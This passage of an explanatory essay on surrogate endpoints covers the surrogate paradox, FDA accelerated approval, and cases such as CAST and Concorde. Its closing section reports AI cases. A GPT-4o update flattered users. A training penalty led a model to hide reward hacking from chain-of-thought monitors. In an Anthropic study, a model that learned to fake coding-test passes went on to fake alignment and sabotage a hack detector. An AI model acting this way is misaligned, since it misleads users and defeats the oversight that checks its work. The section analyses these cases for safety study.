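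1. The outcome rises with the surrogate, or at least never falls: $\mu_0(s)$ does not decrease as $s$ increases.
2. The treatment shifts the surrogate upward across its whole range: $P(S > s \mid T=1) \ge P(S > s \mid T=0)$ for every $s$.
3. The treatment has no harmful residual effect: $\mu_1(s) \ge \mu_0(s)$ for every $s$.

If $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the surrogate values with and without treatment, the proof takes one line:

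$$E[\mu_1(S_1)] \;\ge\; E[\mu_0(S_1)] \;\ge\; E[\mu_0(S_0)].$$

The left side is the average outcome with treatment, and the right side is the average without it. The first step holds because there is no harmful residual effect, and the second because the treatment shifts $S$ upward and the outcome rises with $S$.

A treatment can raise the average of a surrogate $S$ and still increase deaths, even if $S$ determines who survives. Suppose patients survive if $S$ is at least 5 and die otherwise, and everyone has a value of 6 without treatment. If a drug moves half of them to 20 and the other half to 4, the average doubles to 12 and half of the patients die.

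In the worked example, the drug raises everyone's $S$, and health rises with $S$, but treated patients score 2.83 points lower on health than untreated patients with the same $S$. The side effect accounts for 1.5 points of this gap. The rest arises because an untreated patient must be fitter than average to reach an $S$ of 12, while a treated patient reaches it with average fitness. Without the side effect, the drug would be good for patients, but treated patients would still score 1.33 points lower at equal $S$, so a drug can fail these conditions and still help.

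A trial that measures only the surrogate cannot show whether the drug has a harmful residual effect. A second drug might also raise $S$ by 2 but have no side effect. Trials of the two drugs would both show an average $S$ of 10 without the drug and 12 with it, although the second drug adds a point of health and the first takes away half a point. Older studies can show that the outcome rises with the surrogate, but they cannot show the residual effect, which depends on what happens to people who take the new drug.

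*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) adds that confirming all three conditions in an earlier trial protects patients in the next trial only if the relation between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) adopts similar conditions but calls them "strong untestable assumptions".

### Harm to some patients behind an average benefit

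A treatment that helps on average can still harm many people. Ma and colleagues define an individual surrogate paradox. In its simplest form, a drug worsens nobody's surrogate and improving the surrogate harms nobody, yet the drug harms some patients. In one of their examples, the drug raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points and Prentice's criterion holds, but 23.5 percent of patients do worse because of the drug, which means 26.5 percent do better. They mention warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes fatal bleeding in some patients.

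We can't count these patients directly, because we never see the same person both with and without the drug, but a randomised trial can set limits on their share. In CAST, 8.3 percent of patients died on the drugs and 3.5 percent on placebo. Leaving chance aside, the drugs killed between 4.8 percent of patients, if they saved nobody, and 8.3 percent, if they saved everyone who would have died on placebo. Ma and colleagues show how data on the surrogate can sometimes narrow such limits. They also prove that the individual paradox can't occur if the surrogate has only two values and the drug acts only through it, though it can occur with three values.

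### What can researchers test?

Emily Hsiao, Lu Tian and Layla Parast (2026) have turned Taylor and Wang's three conditions into statistical tests for trials that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome. R-universe lists their software as *SurrogateParadoxTest*. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) extends the conditions to patients measured repeatedly. In that setting, the treatment must not lower the surrogate at any visit, given the patient's earlier readings.

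Yin and colleagues study which effects on the outcome can be ruled out when a new trial records only the surrogate. They assume that researchers know the outcomes under the old treatment and the causal effect of the surrogate, and they allow for any hidden confounder. They applied the method to blood pressure in 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes, whose doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below either 120 or 140. Even assuming that treatment works only through blood pressure, its effect on ten-year survival could lie anywhere between a loss of 33 percentage points and a gain of 16.5. To exclude harm, normal blood pressure would have to raise survival by almost 69 points, but only about one person in six died. If the method can't exclude harm for a marker as good as blood pressure, it will do so for very few others, so in practice researchers have to assume something about the confounders.

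Hsiao and colleagues ask how different the new trial would have to be from the old one for the drug to do harm. They generate many altered versions of the old trial's relation between surrogate and outcome, all within a chosen distance of the original, and apply each one to the new surrogate data. The "resilience probability" is the share of versions in which the drug does harm, so a high value is bad despite the name.

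Using the numbers from the worked example, suppose that treated and untreated patients in an earlier trial lay on the same line, with a slope of 1.17. A new drug that raises $S$ by 2 should then add 2.33 points, and it does harm only if its patients fall more than 2.33 points below that line. An analyst who assumes the line for treated patients can shift by at most 1 point in either direction calculates a zero probability of harm, while one who allows shifts of up to 3 points, all equally likely, calculates 11 percent. The invented drug's patients were 2.83 points below the line, so only the second analyst would have had any warning. Neither analyst can use data from the new trial to choose the limit on the shift.

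*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different unknown, the link between how a patient would do with the treatment and how the same patient would do without it. The method rescales the surrogate to perform as well as possible under the least favourable link the analyst considers plausible. When the data are compatible with the surrogate and the outcome moving in opposite directions, it gives the surrogate little or no weight. The drawback is that its predictions are weaker when the surrogate is in fact good.

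More trials would help in choosing the distance, since they show how much the relation between surrogate and outcome varies in practice. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) estimates the probability of the paradox from several completed studies instead of one. This approach still examines how the outcome depends on the surrogate within each study. Trial-level surrogacy compares treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on the outcome, without examining that dependence.

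## How are surrogates validated, and how often do they hold up?

The simplest way to compare treatments' effects on a surrogate with their effects on the outcome is to count trials. In the early 1990s, many HIV trials judged drugs by the CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys. Fleming and DeMets report a tally of 16 trials, and in half of them the treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death.

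| | CD4 count improved | CD4 count did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment slowed progression | 7 trials | 1 trial |
| Treatment did not slow progression | 6 trials | 2 trials |

The top row looks reassuring, but the CD4 count improved almost as often when the treatment did not work. Before seeing the CD4 result, the chance that one of these treatments worked was 8 in 16, or 50 percent. After a favourable result it was 7 in 13, or 54 percent. In general, a favourable result multiplies the odds that a treatment works by

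$$\frac{7/8}{6/8} = \frac{7}{6} \approx 1.17.$$

If only one new drug in five works, a favourable CD4 result raises the chance that a drug works from 20 to about 23 percent. The CD4 result correctly indicated whether the treatment worked in 9 of the 16 trials, while random guessing would be correct in 8 on average. Sixteen trials are too few to estimate these rates precisely, and some of the eight trials counted as failures may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Still, the CD4 count improved in 13 trials and only eight treatments worked, so at least five of the favourable results must have been misleading.

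The Concorde trial, a single large study, also found an improvement in a surrogate (CD4 count) without a clear benefit to patients. It enrolled 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France who had HIV but no symptoms. Half started zidovudine, the first HIV drug, immediately. The others waited until they fell ill or, in many cases, until their CD4 count was persistently low. After three months, the immediate group had about 30 more CD4 cells per microlitre of blood, and the gap lasted for up to three years. But after three years, 18 percent of each group had developed AIDS or died. Survival was 92 percent with immediate treatment and 94 percent with deferred treatment, a difference that chance could explain.

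The gain in CD4 cells was small compared with the healthy level of at least 500 per microlitre, and the virus usually becomes resistant to zidovudine taken alone. But the START trial found in 2015 that early treatment with modern drug combinations cut the rate of serious illness and death by more than half.

### Plotting one effect against the other

Counting trials ignores how large the effects were, so statisticians now usually plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the line to predict a new drug's effect on the outcome from a trial that measured only the surrogate.

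Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes published a version of this method in 1997 and applied it to CD4 counts. Let $\gamma_i$ be the true effect on the surrogate in trial $i$ and $\theta_i$ the true effect on the outcome. The model is

$$\theta_i = \alpha + \beta\gamma_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \tau^2).$$

For a perfect surrogate, $\alpha$ is zero, so a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate doesn't change the outcome. The slope $\beta$ is not zero, and $\tau$ is zero, so every trial lies on the line. In practice $\tau$ is never zero, and its size determines how far off a prediction can be.

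Suppose that each point of improvement in a surrogate predicts a 3 percent reduction in deaths, that no change in the surrogate predicts no change in deaths, and that true effects on deaths vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A drug that improves the surrogate by 5 points should reduce deaths by 15 percent, with a 95 percent prediction interval from about 5 to 25 percent. For a drug that improves it by 3 points, the interval runs from a 19 percent reduction in deaths to a 1 percent increase.

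Researchers usually summarise the plot with trial-level R-squared, the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for:

$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\gamma)}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\gamma) + \tau^2}.$$

In the example, R-squared is 144/169, or 0.85, if the effects on the surrogate in past trials had a standard deviation of 4 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it drops to 0.59, although the line and the scatter around it are the same. A good surrogate can therefore look mediocre if the drugs tested were very similar, and one or two unusually strong drugs can raise R-squared enough to make a mediocre one look good.

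Each trial gives only estimates of the true effects, based on a limited number of patients. If chance adds an error of 2 points to the estimated effect on the surrogate and 8 points to the estimated effect on deaths, a simple regression through the estimates would give a slope of 2.4 instead of 3 and an R-squared of 0.49 instead of 0.85. The two errors can also be related. If the treated group in a trial happens to contain healthier patients, the drug will seem to improve both the surrogate and survival. Several such trials can create a correlation between the estimated effects even when the true effects are unrelated.

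Marc Buyse and colleagues dealt with this in 2000 by modelling all the patients in all the trials together, which separates differences between patients from differences between treatments. The full model was hard to compute. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, describes the usual substitute, which is to estimate the two effects in each trial and then fit the line.

### The surrogate threshold effect

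Any R-squared cutoff for a good enough surrogate is a convention, and researchers choose different ones. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a re-analysis of lung cancer trials, calls values above 0.9 excellent, above 0.75 very good and above 0.5 good.

*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to software for these calculations, summarises a further objection by Mitchell Gail and colleagues. Unless R-squared is exactly 1, a prediction from the surrogate keeps some error however many patients the new trial enrols, whereas the error in a trial that counts deaths shrinks towards zero as the trial grows. In the example above, even a trial of a million people that measured only the surrogate would leave an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points on either side.

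Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical summary, the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict, with stated confidence, that the outcome will improve. In the example it is the point at which the lower end of the prediction interval reaches zero:

$$\gamma_{\text{threshold}} = \frac{1.96\,\tau}{\beta} = \frac{9.8}{3} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}.$$

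A full calculation also allows for uncertainty about the line itself, which raises the threshold. Vilaca and colleagues calculated such thresholds as minimum gains in hip bone density. A surrogate with a high R-squared can still have a threshold that no available drug reaches.

### Why a prediction about patients is not enough

Individual-level surrogacy means that patients with better surrogate results also have better outcomes, whichever treatment they received. Researchers can test this within one trial, so such evidence is far more common. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement* describes how agencies rank the evidence for a surrogate when they decide whether to pay for a drug. A plausible biological mechanism is the weakest evidence, individual-level surrogacy is next, and trial-level surrogacy is the strongest.

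Results at the two levels can differ, as they did for checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, by DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, discusses an analysis of 24 trials of these drugs. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours do not, so doctors often treat shrinkage as a sign that a drug works. Across the trials, however, the correlation between the effect on shrinkage and the effect on survival was only 0.57 (0.23 to 0.89), which gives an R-squared of about 0.32. For progression-free survival, the correlation was 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81), which gives an R-squared of about 0.18.

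This is probably partly because healthier patients respond better and would have lived longer anyway. A patient also has to live long enough for a scan to show that the tumour has shrunk. DeMets and colleagues suggest that both surrogates miss long-term effects, because checkpoint inhibitors control some patients' cancer for years. They propose measuring how long each patient's response lasts, with zero for patients who never respond.

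A surrogate also needs a context of use, meaning the disease, patients and kinds of drug for which evidence supports it. The Institute for Progress notes that progression-free survival predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. DeMets and colleagues go further, arguing that a surrogate may not carry over even to another drug in the same class if that drug has different side effects.

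### How many accepted surrogates have this evidence?

Since 2018 the FDA has published a table of surrogates that have supported drug approvals or could do so. The first version had 101 entries for adults and 56 for children, according to the FDA's *Public posting comprehensive surrogate endpoint table CDER and CBER regulated products*. The table now has more than 200 surrogates but doesn't show how strong the evidence for each one is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* adds that companies planning trials still treat a listing as a mark of acceptance.

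In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), a team led by the epidemiologist Joshua Wallach checked the evidence for 37 of the surrogates, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of the 37, the team found no meta-analysis of trials that compared effects on the surrogate with effects on any clinical outcome. For the other 15, it found 54 meta-analyses, which covered 109 pairs of a surrogate and an outcome. Of the 59 pairs with a reported correlation or R-squared, 10 had at least one result that met the team's standard for strong evidence (a correlation of at least 0.85 or an R-squared of at least 0.72).

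A missing meta-analysis doesn't show that a surrogate is bad. The FDA may hold unpublished data, and some diseases have too few outcome trials to pool. But *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses linking them to outcomes* (Craven, 2024) reports that the FDA lists 17 of the 22 as suitable for traditional approval, which is supposed to require validated surrogates. Joseph Ross, the study's senior researcher, told Craven that some surrogates are strong, such as a breathing test for chronic lung disease and protein in the urine for some kidney diseases.

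Cancer surrogates have been the subject of more validation studies, with mostly disappointing results. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 such studies by the FDA, only one of which found a strong correlation with survival. Even so, most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. Unlike accelerated approvals, these did not carry a duty to confirm a benefit.

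### Accelerated approval and the trials that follow it

The FDA created the faster route, accelerated approval, in 1992, when AIDS patients could not wait for long trials. It allows approval based on "reasonably likely" surrogates for serious diseases with few treatments, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw approval for the drug or for that particular use. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, count 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, half of which were converted, in a median of 3.2 years.

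The FDA can withdraw an approval when a surrogate fails, as it did with the cancer drug bevacizumab for breast cancer. It approved the drug for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because the drug delayed tumour growth. Four later trials did not show that it lengthened lives, partly because the treatment killed some patients. The FDA moved to withdraw the breast cancer approval in late 2010, the manufacturer appealed, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

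"Reasonably likely" can cover very weak evidence. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. People with a milder disease, Becker muscular dystrophy, make a shortened version, typically at 10 to 50 percent of the normal level. Dystrophin was therefore a plausible surrogate, and senior FDA staff thought a drug would need to raise it to at least 10 percent of normal. Boys on the drug eteplirsen reached less than 1 percent, and the FDA approved it in 2016 anyway. In November 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, published trials of two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, any difference in stair climbing between boys on the drugs and boys on placebo was small enough to be due to chance.

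Aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, removes plaques of a protein called amyloid from the brain. After the FDA's advisers voted against regular approval, the agency granted accelerated approval in 2021 because the drug cleared plaques. FDA statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' symptoms in the main trials. Three advisers resigned, and the drug's maker later withdrew it. But lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, slowed patients' decline by about a quarter over 18 months in a large trial, so amyloid clearance may still be a useful surrogate for some drugs.

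*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 confirmatory trials of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. The drug lengthened survival in 34 of the trials and improved quality of life in 14 of the 35 that reported on it. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* examines 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 with more than five years of follow-up. Only 43 percent had shown longer survival or better quality of life, but the FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, a summary by the American Association for Cancer Research, adds that the agency converted seven drugs because tumours shrank, which is itself a surrogate.

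The pattern outside cancer is similar. *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025) covers 50 products given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. The FDA had converted 19 of them to traditional approval, and three had left the market. Ten of the 19 conversions were themselves based on surrogates, so the conversion rate overstates how often surrogates have been shown to predict clinical benefit.

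The survival figures probably understate the drugs' benefit. Many trials let patients in the control group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which narrows the difference in survival. Other trials are too small to detect a modest gain. A drug with "no demonstrated survival benefit" may be useless or harmful, or it may have a benefit that the trial could not detect.

### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

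A law passed in late 2022 let the FDA require companies to start confirmatory trials before accelerated approval and gave it a faster way to withdraw drugs. Under draft guidance from January 2025, a trial counts as under way only if, among other things, it has begun enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. The average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years for approvals before 2014 to 3.2 years for later ones. The more recent average is somewhat too low because slow withdrawals of recent drugs haven't happened yet.

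In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one good trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough for approval, instead of the traditional two. Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA to allow one pivotal trial instead of two for drug approval* reports that the agency may still ask for two when the trial measures a surrogate. In June the agency published draft guidance stating that it prefers clinical endpoints where feasible, with surrogates as an alternative, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). In the draft, the agency also warns that the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work to begin with. The CD4 arithmetic helps show why, since a favourable result on a weak marker barely changes a low starting chance that the drug works.

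The agency has been more flexible with rare diseases. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease of the heart and muscles, after suggesting that the company use thigh muscle strength as the surrogate. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have the disease, too few for the many trials that a trial-level analysis needs. Surrogates are hardest to validate in rare or slowly progressing diseases, but Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026) argues that they matter most there because clinical outcomes are hard to measure.

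### What surrogates have made possible

Accelerated approval brought patients the first effective HIV drugs and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck estimates that its cancer drug pembrolizumab reached patients about three years earlier than it would have through regular approval.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, examined 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020 and their effects in Medicare, the US insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Early access reached about 179,000 patients and added an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months per patient. But three of the approvals accounted for 68 percent of the gain, and more than half of the patients received drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000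 for each year of life gained.

Faster trials may also lead to drugs that companies would not otherwise develop. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study that compared private research spending on blood cancers, where 92 percent of approvals used surrogates, with spending on solid tumours, where 53 percent did. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more investment. Surrogates may not explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of cancer differ in other ways, such as how easily doctors can take samples. The study also estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

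The Institute for Progress argues that the FDA applies its rigour in the wrong place. Researchers spent about twelve years getting the agency to accept bone density, even though the trials they needed already existed, while older surrogates stay on the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints with little scrutiny. Validating a surrogate benefits every company that later uses it, so no single company has much reason to pay for the work.

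### Nobody knows how often surrogates point the wrong way

The famous failures are a selected sample. Doctors know about encainide and torcetrapib because large outcome trials of these drugs had surprising results. Many drugs never get such a trial, and textbook writers have little reason to describe a drug that lowered blood pressure and prevented strokes as expected.

The reviews of accelerated approval are less selective, but they count drugs with no demonstrated benefit rather than drugs that shortened lives. Kaltenboeck and colleagues write that some cancer drugs have delayed tumour growth but reduced survival, most often when the delay was short or the drug very toxic, but they don't give a rate. To calculate one, researchers would have to list every treatment that improved a given surrogate, including those that companies dropped, and estimate each one's effect on the outcome. Counting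 the trials with more deaths on the drug would overstate the problem, because a drug with no effect on survival would show more deaths in about half of its trials.

A trial-level plot can give a probability of harm for a particular drug. In the invented example, a drug that improves the surrogate by 3 points has about a 4 percent chance of increasing deaths, and one that improves it by 1 point has a 27 percent chance. But companies drop the most toxic drugs before large trials, so the real scatter is probably wider than the plot shows. The percentages also hold only if the new drug resembles the earlier ones. Torcetrapib was the first CETP inhibitor to reach an outcome trial, so there were no earlier ones to plot.

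## When have AI changes improved the measured score and caused harm by another route?

AI developers change their models every few weeks and judge most changes by test scores, user ratings or automatic checks. In three cases since 2025, such a measurement improved while something else went wrong. These cases resemble diagram D, the pattern behind the CAST deaths, in which a treatment affects the outcome by a route that the surrogate misses. Nobody has counted harm to people in any of the AI cases, whereas CAST's researchers counted deaths.

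| | ChatGPT update (OpenAI) | Penalty on reasoning (Google) | Coding experiment (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | New training reward based on users' ratings | Penalty for shortcuts that also fell on the model's written reasoning | Training on coding tasks with known loopholes |
| Surrogate that improved | Ratings and preferences in an A/B test | Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning | Score on the coding tasks |
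| Outcome at risk | Users' judgement and mental health | Shortcuts in finished work | Sabotage and deception in other work |
| Suspected route | More agreeable answers | The model stopped mentioning shortcuts | Cheating spread to other behaviour |
| Evidence on the outcome | None for the update itself, only later experiments on users' intentions | Signs of shortcuts in one small training run | Staged tests |

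### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers. OpenAI clearly recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

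OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely when they score well on several reward signals. These signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not report removing the changes one at a time, so we don't know how much of the problem the new signal caused.

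The update then passed most of its checks. It did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions that the company treats as a proxy for usefulness. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. None of its tests before release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users, but this update put people at risk when they were only asking for advice.

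The A/B test's random assignment was sound, but its endpoint was weak. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, all of which are surrogates. It had also used such ratings to help train the model it was testing. A larger test of the same kind would only have shown with more certainty that users liked the update.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to regret flattering advice. But a user whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged may be satisfied with the chatbot for months, so long-term satisfaction is still a surrogate.

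OpenAI promised to block releases on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. However, one correct warning isn't enough to conclude that companies should trust their testers over their metrics, because it doesn't show how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates. To learn that, OpenAI would have to record testers' impressions of every update and compare them with what happened later.

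This case resembles CAST more than torcetrapib, because the same mechanism may produce both the better score and the danger. If flattery raised the ratings, a developer can't remove the flattery and keep the whole gain.

### What do agreeable answers do to people?

OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns but gave no figures for any of them. The best evidence on this route to harm comes from later experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

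The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

This randomised experiment is an example of the surrogate paradox. Good ratings usually go with good answers, but here sycophantic answers raised the ratings and left participants with worse intentions towards other people. A developer who used those ratings to choose between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers would have chosen the harmful kind.

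The experiments still don't demonstrate harm. Participants reported what they intended to do, and people don't always act on their intentions. Some were presumably right about their conflict, so becoming more convinced of their view didn't harm them. The researchers also didn't test the April update itself. Their results make it plausible that the update harmed some users, but they can't show how many or how badly.

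### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of misbehaviour. A common kind is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check its code. Mentions of such loopholes in the reasoning serve as a surrogate for their use.

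*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why monitoring a model's reasoning could work. Developers train a reasoning model on its final answers, not directly on the reasoning that leads to them. If training punishes answers that reveal an intention to misbehave, the intention may disappear from the answers but remain visible in the reasoning. The reasoning is therefore a useful surrogate only as long as training doesn't penalize it.

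In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. It did so in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied the release of its new model. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. Vincent Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures on the forum LessWrong:

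- Words related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent during the run.
- Features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 percent more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, and that the features of its solutions track the true number. At the start, about 11 shortcuts were silent and 89 were open. By the end there were 126, about 46 silent and 80 open. An analyst who looked only at the wording would have expected 39, less than a third of the estimated 126.

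By this estimate, the number of openly discussed shortcuts fell by about 10 percent, far less than the wording did. The model may have written less about each shortcut or used vaguer terms. The word count may also include loopholes that the model considered and rejected.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop in this one. But the comparison only covers the wording, and the 26 percent rise in suspicious solutions may have had nothing to do with the penalty, since models often find more loopholes as training goes on.

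The case is therefore a clear example of a surrogate that improved while the outcome it stood for did not. It is a weaker example of diagram D, which also requires the intervention to cause harm. The penalty was like scrubbing the stain off smokers' fingers, after which a doctor who relied on the stain would miss some smokers.

OpenAI researchers had already produced the same effect on purpose. In *CoT Monitoring*, they had one model read another's reasoning while it worked on coding tasks. This monitor caught 95 percent of the systematic cheating, compared with 60 percent for a monitor given only the actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Light training made the model behave better, but with more training it kept cheating and stopped revealing its plans in its reasoning. The monitor's verdict was a useful surrogate at first and became misleading with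 further training, as blood sugar seems to have done in the ACCORD trial when it was pushed too far.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accident to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Reasoning can still be incomplete when it isn't penalised. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. In a further experiment, models learned to exploit planted hints to earn rewards almost every time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. The model in Google's run was far more open at the start and had mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts.

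### Cheating on code that spread to other behaviour

Developers reward coding models for passing automatic tests, so a model that fools the tests gets a higher score, which overstates how well it can program. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examined whether learning to cheat also changes how a model behaves in other situations.

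Researchers took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it further on made-up documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. One trick is a command that ends the program early and reports success, so the grader counts every test as passed. Training on these documents alone did not significantly increase misbehaviour on the researchers' tests, and the model cheated less than 1 percent of the time at the start of the next stage. That stage was reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from the training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers chose these tasks because the tricks worked on them.

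When the model learned to cheat during training, it also began to do worse on all of the researchers' tests of misbehaviour, although training had never rewarded the behaviour those tests measured. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers contained reasoning about pretending to share its developers' values. In another test, it worked on the research project's own code and had to build a detector for reward hacking. It tried to sabotage this work 12 percent of the time, and its detectors were on average 65 percent as effective as those of a model that had never learned to cheat.

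This case is the closest of the three to diagram D. The training raised the coding score and also caused misbehaviour that no coding score could have detected. Stricter coding tests would have caught the cheating but not the sabotage.

In one experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The harm therefore depended mainly on how the training context framed the cheating, and the researchers could remove most of the harm without changing the behaviour that raised the score. In this respect the case is closer to torcetrapib, whose side effect chemists could avoid, than to CAST.

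The researchers also gave the cheating model ordinary safety training, which rewards good behaviour in chat. The model then behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it used tools to carry out tasks as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

Anthropic built this experiment to make the effect likely, much as researchers block a dog's artery before they test a heart drug. It supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks with loopholes, and these cheats had not occurred in the real training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other studies of how general the effect is have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the effect outside a company's production training. OpenAI ran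 two of Anthropic's tests on a model from its own training and found no misaligned answers. But successful cheating was very rare throughout that training, so we can learn little from this result about a model that cheats most of the time.

### What would a trial like CAST measure?

CAST randomised only patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed extra heartbeats. A company could copy this design for a chatbot update by giving the new version to a large group for a few weeks and keeping the users whose ratings went up. It would then switch a random half of them back to the old version and follow everyone for months. The endpoints would be harms such as hospital admission for self-harm or psychosis, stopping prescribed medicines, or losing savings by following bad advice. An independent board would review the data during the trial and could stop it early, as CAST's did.

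Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 suffers a serious event in a given month and that the update raises the rate to 1.5 in 10,000. The company would need about 785,000 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An A/B test with 10,000 users in each group would record, on average, one event on the old version and one or two on the new one. If the update reached the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025, it would cause 25,000 extra events a month.

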